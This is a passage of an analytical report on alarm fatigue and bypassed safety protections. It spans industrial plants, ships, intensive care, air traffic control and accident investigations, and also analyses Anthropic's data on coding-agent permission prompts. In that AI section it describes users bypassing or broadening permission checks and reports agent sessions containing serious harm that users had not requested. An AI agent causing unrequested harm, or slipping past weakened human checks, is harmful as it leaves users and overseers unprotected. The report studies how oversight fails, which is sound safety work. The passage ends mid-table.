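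The right-hand cells show how much a person would add as a backup to the gate. Of the 116 commands that the gate allowed, testers caught 6. Adding these testers to the gate would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers and the gate had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the gate missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, much as a common cause can make identical sensors fail together.

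Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. This may well be the cry-wolf effect, but Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned the number of earlier prompts. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would mean the late group had more careless people from the start. To settle this, the researchers would have to randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command after, say, 5, 20 or 50 harmless ones.

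Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. They did worse than the experiments by Manzey and colleagues might suggest, given that the prompt displayed the evidence they needed. But participants in those experiments knew that checking alarms was part of the job and could earn a bonus for doing well.

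The setting may have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted files, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. With 1,053 testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points, so the setting is a much larger source of doubt than the sample size.

The comparison with the gate is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how often the gate blocked commands needlessly in this experiment. A gate that blocked every command would score 100 percent and be useless. The 0.4 percent rate of needless blocks mentioned earlier came from Anthropic employees' own work, so it can't simply be combined with the 89 percent here.

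The testers' rejection rate for harmless prompts is also missing, so the late-session result could reflect almost no ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Someone who rejected 5 percent of all prompts at random would also catch 5 percent of the dangerous ones, and that rate is not far above the 3 percent of prompts that users normally reject.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in an announcement that the gate would become the default. The announcement does not list the commands or explain how the company chose them, which matters because a gate will do well on the kinds of danger its designers had in mind. But a slightly favourable selection would not explain the gap, since testers would have had to block nearly 800 more commands to match the gate. The study gives strong evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when approving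 prompts under these conditions, but weaker evidence that long runs of harmless prompts cause the misses.

### From an hour in a laboratory to years at a console

Experiments are better than operating records at showing causes. A plant with many false alarms may also have old instruments, too few staff and poor training, any of which could slow its operators. Manzey and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning students to the alarm conditions at random. However, they varied the share of real alarms by changing how common faults were, which also changed how far participants could trust silence. When 10 percent of alarms were real, there was no fault 98 percent of the time that no alarm sounded, but when 90 percent were real, this fell to 41 percent. The experiment therefore shows the overall effect of rare faults, which is useful for plants, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

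Trained staff encounter false alarms under different conditions than the participants did. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm-prone alert heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes, more than half of them real. An operator at the standards' acceptable rate of six an hour would take a 12-hour shift to hear that many, and might work for years without a real emergency. In that time the operator may learn which alarm goes off whenever a certain pump starts, and ignore that one while trusting the rest. The operator may also stop believing that a serious alarm could be real. Experiments lasting an hour or so can't show which habit will prevail.

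The consequences also differ between experiments and plants. Participants in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues received 7 euros and could earn up to 8 more. A plant operator who ignores a real alarm could be injured, which favours answering alarms, while one who stops production needlessly may have to explain the loss to a manager, which favours waiting.

These experiments mainly recorded whether people responded, how quickly and how accurately. Staff who face the same nuisance alarm every week can also raise its limit, hide it or disconnect it. Laboratory response times therefore can't show how often staff would disable an alarm.

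## Records of alarms and bypasses in working systems

Logs from working systems cover months or years instead of an hour in a laboratory. Control systems record each alarm automatically, so alarm counts are plentiful. Bypasses are recorded less consistently, and a missed departure may not be recorded at all.

### Alarm rates in plants and ships

In the 1990s, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems that engineers still cite. Bransby and Jenkinson's *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997) reports that the survey showed significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. Their *Alarming performance* (1998) gives performance data and examples of successful improvements. HSE's full report concluded that the alarm problems behind the Milford Haven explosion were widespread in industry and could be prevented.

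*Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) cites the survey and EEMUA for an industry average of two to four alarms every ten minutes. The recommended maximum is two, so a typical operator would be at the limit or well past it. The survey's figure for steady running is higher still, at one alarm every two minutes, or five every ten.

*Alarm Management* describes an Esso site where operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, close to the recommended maximum, but once received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. According to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering colloquium, the British nuclear power station Sizewell B would have averaged about 6,500 alarms a day without filtering and shelving. Many of them came from routine maintenance.

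Ships have similar problems. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) summarises a 2007 field study by Rødseth and colleagues. A cruise ship's engine room had 370 alarms in 40 hours, and a tanker that lost part of its electrical power had 206 in the first 115 seconds.

| Record | Alarms every ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Recommended maximum average for one operator | 2 |
| Industry average cited by Atkinson | 2 to 4 |
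| Cruise ship engine room, 40-hour voyage | 1.5 |
| Shipboard average from the 2007 study | 13 |
| Sizewell B, without filtering and shelving | 45 |
| Esso site, 12-hour shift with 8,500 alarms | 118 |
| Chinese power station described earlier, March 2014 | 119 |

The table doesn't show how common each rate is, because engineers have more reason to publish logs from troubled sites than from quiet ones. The target is for one operator, so the rates also need to be adjusted for the number of operators before they are compared with it. If four operators shared the power station's alarms equally, each would get about 30 every ten minutes.

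Many alarms can be useless even when the alarm rate is low. The cruise ship's rate was within the target, yet 42 percent of its alarms, about 155, required no action from the crew.

More recently, Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships, examined over 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships, covering about 48,000 hours. It found too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms. The events averaged more than 800 an hour, but one alarm can produce several events, such as its start, acknowledgement and end. Even at ten events per alarm, the average would be 83 alarms an hour, about seven times the most an operator can manage.

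### Where the alarms come from

VanCamp attributed 80 percent of the alarm load to a few alarm points, while OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* cites evidence from EEMUA and HSE that they account for half. Guy found a similar concentration in plant logs from early 2016, and frequent alarms distorted the plant's other performance figures. He estimated that targeted suppression could cut the alarm rate by 30 percent. A plant with four alarms every ten minutes would then have 2.8, which is still too many.

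Guy also found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* gives two examples from offshore platforms. On a Mediterranean gas platform, half of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, and operators said the priorities did not help them decide which to answer first. A North Sea oil platform had 189 emergency alarms, compared with EEMUA's benchmark of about 20 critical alarms.

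A standing alarm is already on, so it can't sound again if conditions get worse. OE Digital describes it as a disabled alarm in effect. The usual causes are a faulty instrument, a badly chosen limit or equipment that is out of service. A site with nine standing alarms meets EEMUA's target of fewer than ten, but it could still have nine dangerous conditions that would produce no new warning. These alarms won't appear in a bypass log because nobody decided to bypass them.

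A log can't show which alarms were useful, so surveys often ask the operators. HSE's survey introduced a questionnaire in which operators put each alarm into one of five categories, from needing action to being a nuisance. Atkinson tested whether operators agreed by having 13 of them work through the same 28 alarms in a simulator. One alarm received ratings in all five categories. Five operators said it needed action, three said it needed a check, and the other five chose "noted", "little use" or "nuisance".

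Overall agreement among operators was 0.175 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Six operators in a second exercise scored 0.196. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The mix of alarms may explain part of the low score, since operators rated many of them as needing action and some of that agreement is counted as chance. Still, a nuisance percentage based on one operator's ratings could change considerably if a colleague did the rating.

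### Trips left in test or bypass

Records of disabled trips are much harder to find than alarm counts. Foord's examples come partly from personal experience and private communications, so they show how trips end up disabled but not how often.

At one plant handling liquefied natural gas, somebody tested a low-temperature trip and left it in the test position. Liquid at −160°C then leaked into an ordinary steel pipe, which could have cracked in the cold, but staff noticed in time. At a power station, a trip failed its annual test and failed again a year later because nobody had repaired it.

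Suppose technicians forget to take a trip out of test mode after one test in 50, an invented figure, and nobody notices until the next test. The trip is off 2 percent of the time on average. For the single sensor described earlier, undetected hardware failures made the protection unavailable only 0.5 percent of the time. Testing twice as often would halve the hardware figure but leave the 2 percent unchanged, because technicians would forget twice as often and each lapse would last half as long. To reduce the 2 percent, the plant needs a second person to check the trip after each test or a display that shows when it is off.

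Foord also describes another gas plant, where operators had to reset each alarm by hand before it could sound again. They bypassed irritating alarms by deliberately leaving them unreset instead of following the formal suppression procedure. This would make the alarm log at such a plant look better, because an alarm that had been repeating all day would appear only once.

Alarm rates and bypasses therefore have to be read together. A sudden fall in alarms may mean that technicians fixed an instrument or that operators found a way to silence it. The log of approved bypasses isn't enough to tell which happened, because it omits the unofficial ones. According to Schliemann-Haug's report, IEC 62061, the safety standard for industrial machinery, does not count alarms as reducing risk, because machine operators often ignore them and carry on.

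### False alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors provide better evidence on false alarms because clinicians can check an alarm against several other measurements of the same patient. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm and waveform from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days.

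The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes from their beds, which is more than the recommended maximum for a plant operator.

Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm. They counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if, for example, the patient's arterial pressure had not fallen or a heartbeat was visible in any of the seven recorded views of the heart's electrical activity. They judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false, leaving about 1,400 true ones.

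Some true alarms were also unnecessary. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

The causes of the alarms included faulty readings and tight limits. When the electrical signal was weak in some views, the monitor missed heartbeats and raised alarms for pauses that had not occurred. Using all seven views would help prevent these false alarms without loosening any limit. The hospital had also made some settings stricter than the manufacturer's. Its upper heart-rate limit was 130 beats a minute instead of 150, and it had made the alarm for atrial fibrillation audible, although some patients have this irregular rhythm continuously. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

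Other studies find a similar excess of alarms, but they define false alarms differently. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites Lawless's count of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit over seven days. Staff recorded 68 percent as false and 26 percent as caused by their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5.5 percent led to a change in treatment. Counting the alarms caused by handling as false would raise the false share to 95 percent.

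Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary care unit, and nearly half came from equipment other than monitors, such as infusion pumps and ventilators.

A few patients can produce most of the alarms, as a few alarm points do in a plant. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* cites one study in which a quarter of the patients produced two thirds of the alarms. It also cites a study in which setting limits for each patient reduced false alarms by 43 percent. A limit of 130 beats a minute may be sensible for most patients but useless for one whose heart rate is always higher.

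### Delays and missed events in hospitals

A delay before the alarm sounds could prevent many of the alarms set off by brief episodes. In Drew and colleagues' sample, a delay long enough to outlast the short runs of ventricular tachycardia would have removed about 156 true but unnecessary alarms. It would also have postponed the 12 or so that might have required treatment. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for alarms on measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen.

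The alarms a delay removes are easier to count than the harm it causes. The estimate mentioned earlier, that a five-second delay would remove 49 percent of alarms in trauma resuscitation, covers only the number of alarms. A hospital also needs to know how many patients would get treatment too late because of the delay, and what harm would follow. Waiting makes sense for a short dip in oxygen that recovers by itself, but it is much riskier when the heart has stopped.

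The 88.8 percent figure has a similar gap. Drew and colleagues started from alarms and checked whether each one was true, so their sample excluded any dangerous rhythm that set off no alarm. Finding those missed events would also require searching the stored waveforms from all the hours without alarms, which is far more work.

One of their criteria could also hide a missed event. They counted some alarms that lasted over a minute as false if the medical record showed no sign that staff had recognised an emergency. This is reasonable for a stopped heart, because the patient would collapse, but less certain for ventricular tachycardia, which some patients tolerate for a while. A real episode that everyone overlooked could then count as a false alarm, although the other measurements would often reveal the mistake.

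Noise can directly cause missed events. If interference on the heart signal lasts long enough, the monitor suspends all detection of abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. It sounds a warning, but staff who have heard thousands of technical alarms may not hurry to answer it. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or turned them off inappropriately.

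### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Frequent false alarms do not always make people ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this cry-wolf effect among US air traffic controllers, whose alerting system warns them that two aircraft may pass too close together. The researchers used aircraft tracks to examine nearly 500 alerts and the controllers' responses.

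Almost half of the alerts to air traffic controllers were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

That last finding may explain why the result differs from the laboratory results. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar continuously and use the alert as a backup, so a controller who ignores one has usually already judged the situation. This fits Manzey's finding that the cry-wolf effect shrinks when people can check an alarm.

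Slightly more than half of the air traffic alerts were real, which is also a higher share than in many other settings. Getty's participants showed a clear slowdown only when the share of true alerts fell to 25 percent. In Drew and colleagues' intensive care sample, about 11 percent of the alarms were true, so the air traffic result gives little reassurance about intensive care units.

Ignoring a true conflict alert is a serious but rare error, so a few hundred alerts may include no cases even if the risk has increased. Comparing centres also mixes the effect of false alerts with differences in traffic, airspace and local practice. The study is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect among these controllers, but it can't rule out a small one.

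### What approval rates show about AI agents

Users of coding agents can deal with needless interruptions more easily than plant operators or nurses can, because they can turn the prompts off in the settings. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code in 2026 show that many users do this.

| Measure | Share | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | All permission prompts |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% | Plans presented for approval |
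| Manually created a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Have ever bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

An approval rate of 97 percent does not prove that a user is inattentive. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous commands and 20 that are harmless but unhelpful. A careful user who rejects only those 30 has an approval rate of 97 percent. A user who rejects 30 prompts at random has the same rate and will probably approve all 10 dangerous commands. Anthropic could tell the two users apart only if it knew which prompts each had rejected, as it did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

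The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach to the task, but has little reason to reject a prompt to run a routine test. The higher rejection rate for plans is therefore not firm evidence that users read plans more carefully.

The users who still see prompts are also a selected group. Someone who has allowed all Python commands no longer gets prompts for them, and sessions that bypass the checks produce no prompts to count. If people mostly exempt commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should involve more doubtful commands than average, which would make the 97 percent more worrying than it first appears.

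### How much protection a bypass removes

A shell is the text interface an agent uses to run commands on a computer, and an allow-rule lets some of those commands run without a permission prompt. A rule that permits one harmless command removes very little protection, but Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone with an allow-rule has one broad enough to bypass most of the checks.

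The share with an allow-rule was 49.5 percent in June 2026 and was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in place after the task that prompted it ends, like an alarm an operator shelved with no time limit. Anthropic's automatic gate now sets these very broad rules aside, so they no longer let commands skip its check.

The earlier formula for missed departures requires the share of dangerous actions that run unchecked, and none of these percentages measures it. A quarter of sessions start with the checks off, but those sessions could be unusually long, or contain mostly harmless experiments on isolated machines. People may also adjust their checking to the risk. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, Gusto engineer Chad Kunsman leaves the automatic mode for sensitive work on live infrastructure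 and verifies each action by hand. If most users did the same, the number of unchecked sessions would overstate the risk.

This habit also complicates Anthropic's comparison of harm in real use. From May to June 2026, the company examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic gate. If users choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Kunsman does, those sessions could contain more serious harm even when people review commands carefully.

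Counting only flagged sessions adds another uncertainty. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 automatic sessions would contain serious harm, which reverses the comparison. Anthropic doesn't publish the real flagging rates.

### Why people switch the checks off

According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built his own filter because colleagues hated watching for approval prompts. The filter approved actions automatically 90 percent of the time and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Nuro did not allow engineers to skip permissions entirely because it considered that too dangerous.

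These accounts show that nuisance prompts can lead to bypassing, as the unreset alarms did at the gas plant. They can't show how many sessions were bypassed for that reason, especially since Anthropic chose the customers. Other users may switch off even perfectly accurate prompts because they want an agent to run overnight, when nobody is there to approve anything. A session log records the setting but not the reason for it.

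Comparing users who see many prompts with those who see few wouldn't settle the question either. Heavy users see more of them, but they are also more experienced and more likely to know how to turn the prompts off. Comparisons between plants are hard to interpret for the same reason.

A change that reaches some users before others is more informative than one that reaches everyone at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic gate the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, while business customers on its Enterprise plan still had to choose it. Anthropic could track users on both kinds of plan who had already set their sessions to bypass the checks. If more of them gave up the bypass on the plans that changed first, that would suggest they had mainly wanted to avoid needless prompts. But some of those users also received a message inviting them to switch, which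 could produce the same result, so Anthropic would have to send it to both groups or to neither.

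## Accidents in which a warning was missed, disabled or delayed

Most missed departures come to light only after an accident, when official investigators find out why no warning or halt came in time. Such investigations followed refinery explosions at Grangemouth, Scotland, in 1987 and Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, an airliner crash on Guam in 1997, and a fatal collision with a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. All four sites had some protection against what happened, but it failed for a different reason each time.

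### Milford Haven: a flood of alarms

The accident at the Milford Haven refinery began with a thunderstorm on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994. According to the accident database of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lightning cut the refinery's power for 0.4 seconds, and further power dips followed. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly. Safety valves on the crude oil unit opened, and another lightning strike set fire to the escaping vapour. During the morning, staff shut down the crude oil unit and every unit it supplied except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oils into lighter fuels.

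The cracker had briefly lost its feed and then regained it, which upset its liquid levels. An outlet valve on one of its vessels, the debutaniser, was stuck shut, though the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the vessel. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare that burns off waste gas.

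Before gas reaches the flare, it passes through a drum that removes any liquid. A large compressor on the cracker had also shut down, which sent a heavy load of vapour into the flare system. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that was corroded and designed only for gas. The pipe broke at a bend and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away. The explosion occurred at 13:23, more than four hours after the storm had passed. It injured 26 people but killed nobody, partly because few staff were on site on a Sunday. According to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020), the refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

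The cracker's two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds, according to HSE's full investigation report of 1997. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have received them at about 13 times the recommended peak rate. At 19 seconds per alarm, the best average in the Louisiana experiments, each operator would have needed about 43 minutes to handle half of them.

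The alarm priorities did little to help operators choose which alarms to answer when they couldn't answer them all. HSE's investigators found that 87 percent of the cracker's 2,040 alarms had high priority, whereas later guidance recommends about 5 percent. If the alarms in the flood had the same mix, hiding everything below high priority would have removed only about one in eight.

The operators' screens also showed individual parts of the plant, but HSE found that they did not provide the necessary overviews of the whole process. A mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it, would have been especially useful. For example, if 100 tonnes an hour go in and 60 come out, liquid is collecting somewhere, whatever the valve indicator shows. The investigation recommended adding mass balance summaries to the displays and training staff to calculate the balances themselves.

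A quieter alarm system alone would probably not have prevented the explosion. HSE lists among the failures attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and the operators had hours to stop it, not just the last 11 minutes. The plant's automatic shutdowns covered three areas that its designers had identified as critical (the main reaction system, the compressor and a set of machines that recovered power), but not the flare drum.

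An earlier modification had also reduced the time available. The drum originally had an automatic system that pumped liquid quickly into storage tanks. According to Marsh, the refinery had replaced it years before the accident with a slower system that returned the liquid to the process, to lose less of it. The Joint Research Centre entry notes that no recorded safety assessment of the change was available. A drum that empties more slowly overfills sooner, so an alarm set at the same level leaves less time to respond.

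### Grangemouth: a disconnected trip

The BP refinery at Grangemouth had a hydrocracker, a unit that turns waxy oils into lighter fuels by treating them with hydrogen at high pressure. A mixture of liquid and gas flowed from its reactors into a separator at 155 bar. The liquid settled to the bottom and flowed through control valves into a second separator, which ran at about 9 bar. Liquid covering the first separator's outlet kept the gas from following. If the liquid ran out while a valve was open, hydrogen at 155 bar would enter the second separator, which could burst at about 50 bar.

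An extra-low-level trip was meant to protect against this. Two float switches near the bottom of the first separator would close both control valves and keep them closed until the liquid level recovered. On the morning of 22 March 1987 neither valve could respond. According to HSE's *The fires and explosion at BP Oil (Grangemouth) Refinery Ltd* (1989), somebody had deliberately disconnected the trip wiring of one valve about five years earlier. A handwritten note on a wiring plan read "disconnected temporarily". Fire had damaged the other valve's trip device in 1986, and staff had removed and bypassed it instead of replacing it.

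HSE could not establish why the first trip was disconnected and gives three possible reasons. One is that the liquid often swirled and set off the trip needlessly, which disrupted production at high flow rates. Staff may also have thought the trip was redundant, since it had originally protected a turbine that the refinery removed in the 1970s. Or the operators may have disconnected it because it stopped them from draining the vessel completely before a shutdown. Only the first reason involves nuisance trips, so although the accident is strong evidence that people defeat trips, it is weaker evidence that they do so because of nuisance trips.

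Those who studied the refinery's safety assumed that the trip worked. An audit in 1975 had confirmed that it was critical, because the relief valve on the second separator could not cope with a rush of gas. In 1980 a contractor studied the relief valves and, assuming the trip would work, did not recommend more capacity. But many operators knew the trip did not work, because they had taken the level below its setting and seen the valve stay open. In 1985 the senior instrument engineer mentioned the disconnection in a memo, but nobody followed it up.

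Operators had also come to depend on the bypass. Wax could set in the pipes between the two separators in cold weather, and supervisors allowed operators to clear it by opening a valve by hand and letting warm liquid or gas through, which they could not have done with the trip connected. The instruction in the log was to proceed "with caution and care". About two years before the explosion, an operator heard gas surging into the second separator, and its relief valve opened. A colleague closed the control valve in time. Nobody reported the incident to a supervisor, so it was not investigated.

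At about 1:30 a.m. on the last night, shortly after restarting following repairs, the unit tripped again, on high temperature. Staff found no overheating, and the temperature circuits tested normal, so they concluded that the trip was spurious. They overrode it and held the unit on standby, with no fresh feed, until a supervisor could come in. The operator who took over the controls at 6 a.m. had no experience of a long standby.

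During standby, almost no liquid flowed into the first separator to replace what left it. The liquid level fell below 20 percent on the main gauge, a float in a tube, and the ordinary low-level alarm sounded. The operator had acknowledged it by 6:20, 40 minutes before the explosion.

He did not act on it because he trusted a different gauge. Wax had sometimes caused false readings on the float gauge, so several operators preferred a second one that sensed the level with radiation. The second gauge covered only the middle of the vessel, with its 0 and 100 percent marks corresponding to 38 and 63 percent on the float gauge. That morning its chart showed a steady 10 percent, which would have been a safe level of about 40 percent on the float gauge. But the pen was out of position and drew a line at 10 percent when the reading was zero. If the chart had correctly shown zero, he could have concluded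 only that the level was below 38 percent.

A check on an alarm helps only if it works over the range where the danger lies. Here the operator had a second reading, but it falsely reassured him. The 1975 audit had recommended separate connections to the vessel for its level instruments, but the refinery fitted the second gauge instead.

Somebody opened one of the control valves by hand, and hydrogen broke through. HSE never learned who did this or why, though it may have been to clear wax. HSE calculated that with the valve 40 percent open, the last of the liquid would have drained in four minutes, and the second separator would have burst 108 seconds later. With the valve open wider, the separator could have burst as little as 22 seconds after the liquid drained. The 20-tonne vessel exploded at 7 a.m. and killed a contractor. A fragment weighing nearly three tonnes landed a kilometre away.

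The trip might not have saved the vessel even if its wiring had been intact, because its float switches may not have detected the low level. HSE found signs that one switch had been wrongly assembled and that wax or dirt had blocked the pipe to the other. The alarm that shared those switches had been lit for many months until its bulbs failed, and operators had dismissed it as spurious. If the trip had been connected, however, a switch stuck in that state would probably have held the valves shut, and the unit could not have run normally until somebody repaired the fault. Disconnecting the trip allowed the unit to keep running with the fault unrepaired.

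Grangemouth is also an unusual case in which an apparently needless halt helped to cause harm, because the 1:30 trip put the plant into the rare condition in which the accident happened. HSE does not establish what caused that trip, so it may not have been spurious. Even so, the accident is an example of the risk from restarts and other disruption that the rough formula for harm includes.

### Guam: a warning removed from almost all the airspace

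Korean Air flight 801 was approaching Guam in rain early on 6 August 1997. The radio beam that guides aircraft down a steady slope to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above the minimum height on the chart for each stage. The captain went below two of those minimums, and the Boeing 747 hit a hill about 3 miles short of the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

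A computer on the ground should have detected the descent. The minimum safe altitude warning system compares each aircraft's height on radar with the lowest safe height for its position, and alerts an air traffic controller if the aircraft is too low. On Guam the system produced many nuisance alerts. In March 1993 staff prepared new settings that confined it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the centre. This was less than 4 percent of the area within 55 nautical miles, so an aircraft near the airport could no longer set off the alert, however low it flew.

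NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page exhibit apparently written by the FAA, gives the history of the change. Staff on Guam, in the FAA's regional office and at its technical centre reportedly agreed on it as a temporary measure until somebody found a better solution. No document records the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July noted that the system was operating but inhibited. It also mentioned a notice warning pilots, but nobody could later find the notice. New software introduced in April 1996 kept the same ring. The temporary measure had been in place for two and a half years when the crash happened.

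According to FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the investigators determined that the original system would have alerted the approach controller about 64 seconds before impact. They judged this enough time for the controller to call the control tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to climb.

The time does look sufficient, but the outcome also depends on whether each person would have acted. The approach controller failed to monitor the flight after handing it to the tower, which is one reason the investigators called his performance substandard. An aural alert might have drawn his attention back to the flight, or he might have become used to dismissing such alerts. In the earlier study, US controllers showed no sign of ignoring real alerts, but slightly more than half of all the alerts in that study were real, whereas nearly all of those on Guam would have been false.

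The crew had also received warnings in the cockpit. An alerting system called out their height, and the first officer told the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly to either. A call from the tower would have come from outside the cockpit and probably earlier, which might have prevented the accident. The investigators could calculate the 64 seconds from radar data, but how a tired captain would have responded is a matter of judgement.

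Investigators concluded that the accident was probably caused by the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. Fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed, as did the FAA, which had deliberately inhibited the warning system and failed to manage it adequately.

The FAA restored the system to full operation on 23 August, 17 days after the crash. It first adjusted the settings to reduce excessive alerts, but the facility still received an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, controllers would have received roughly 16,000 nuisance alerts in the two and a half years when the system was off. Checking each one for a minute would have taken them about 270 hours. That is little time for a good chance of preventing the crash, but the estimate leaves out the harder problem that controllers might have stopped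 paying attention to the alerts.

The speed of the repair suggests that staff could have found a narrower remedy earlier, perhaps by reshaping the warning area to exclude only the places that produced false alerts. The people who made the change in 1993 lacked the attention and resources that follow a disaster, but they had more than two years to find such a remedy before the disaster happened.

### Tempe: one second of waiting

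On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
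|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detected her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
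| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, too close to steer around, and a one-second wait began |
| 0.2 | The wait ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". Its engineers were concerned about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency that required a manoeuvre, it therefore waited for a second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

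This is an on-delay, and it took up one second of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 43 miles an hour. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 26 metres to stop from that speed. If the car had braked at once, it would still have hit her, but at about 17 miles an hour if the brakes reached full force immediately. Hard braking after the wait could have slowed it only to about 37 miles an hour, and it hit her at 39.

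The rule for what happened after the wait made things worse, because the car would not brake hard if it could no longer prevent the collision. The designers had counted a late response as useless. But people can often survive a slower impact when a faster one would kill them, so the benefit of responding falls gradually as time passes.

Even so, the classification accounted for more of the lost time than the suppression did. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as newly detected and so never identified her as crossing the road. The effect resembles an on-delay that restarts after every contrary reading. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing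 away from a crosswalk.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, and had cut staffing from two operators per car to one some months before the crash. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off. Uber's installation disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the collision with its system working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the result is so lopsided that a modest bias would not change it.

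The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber removed the one-second suppression after the crash.

### Who loosened the tolerance, and who knew

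| Accident | How the protection weakened | What record existed | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|---|
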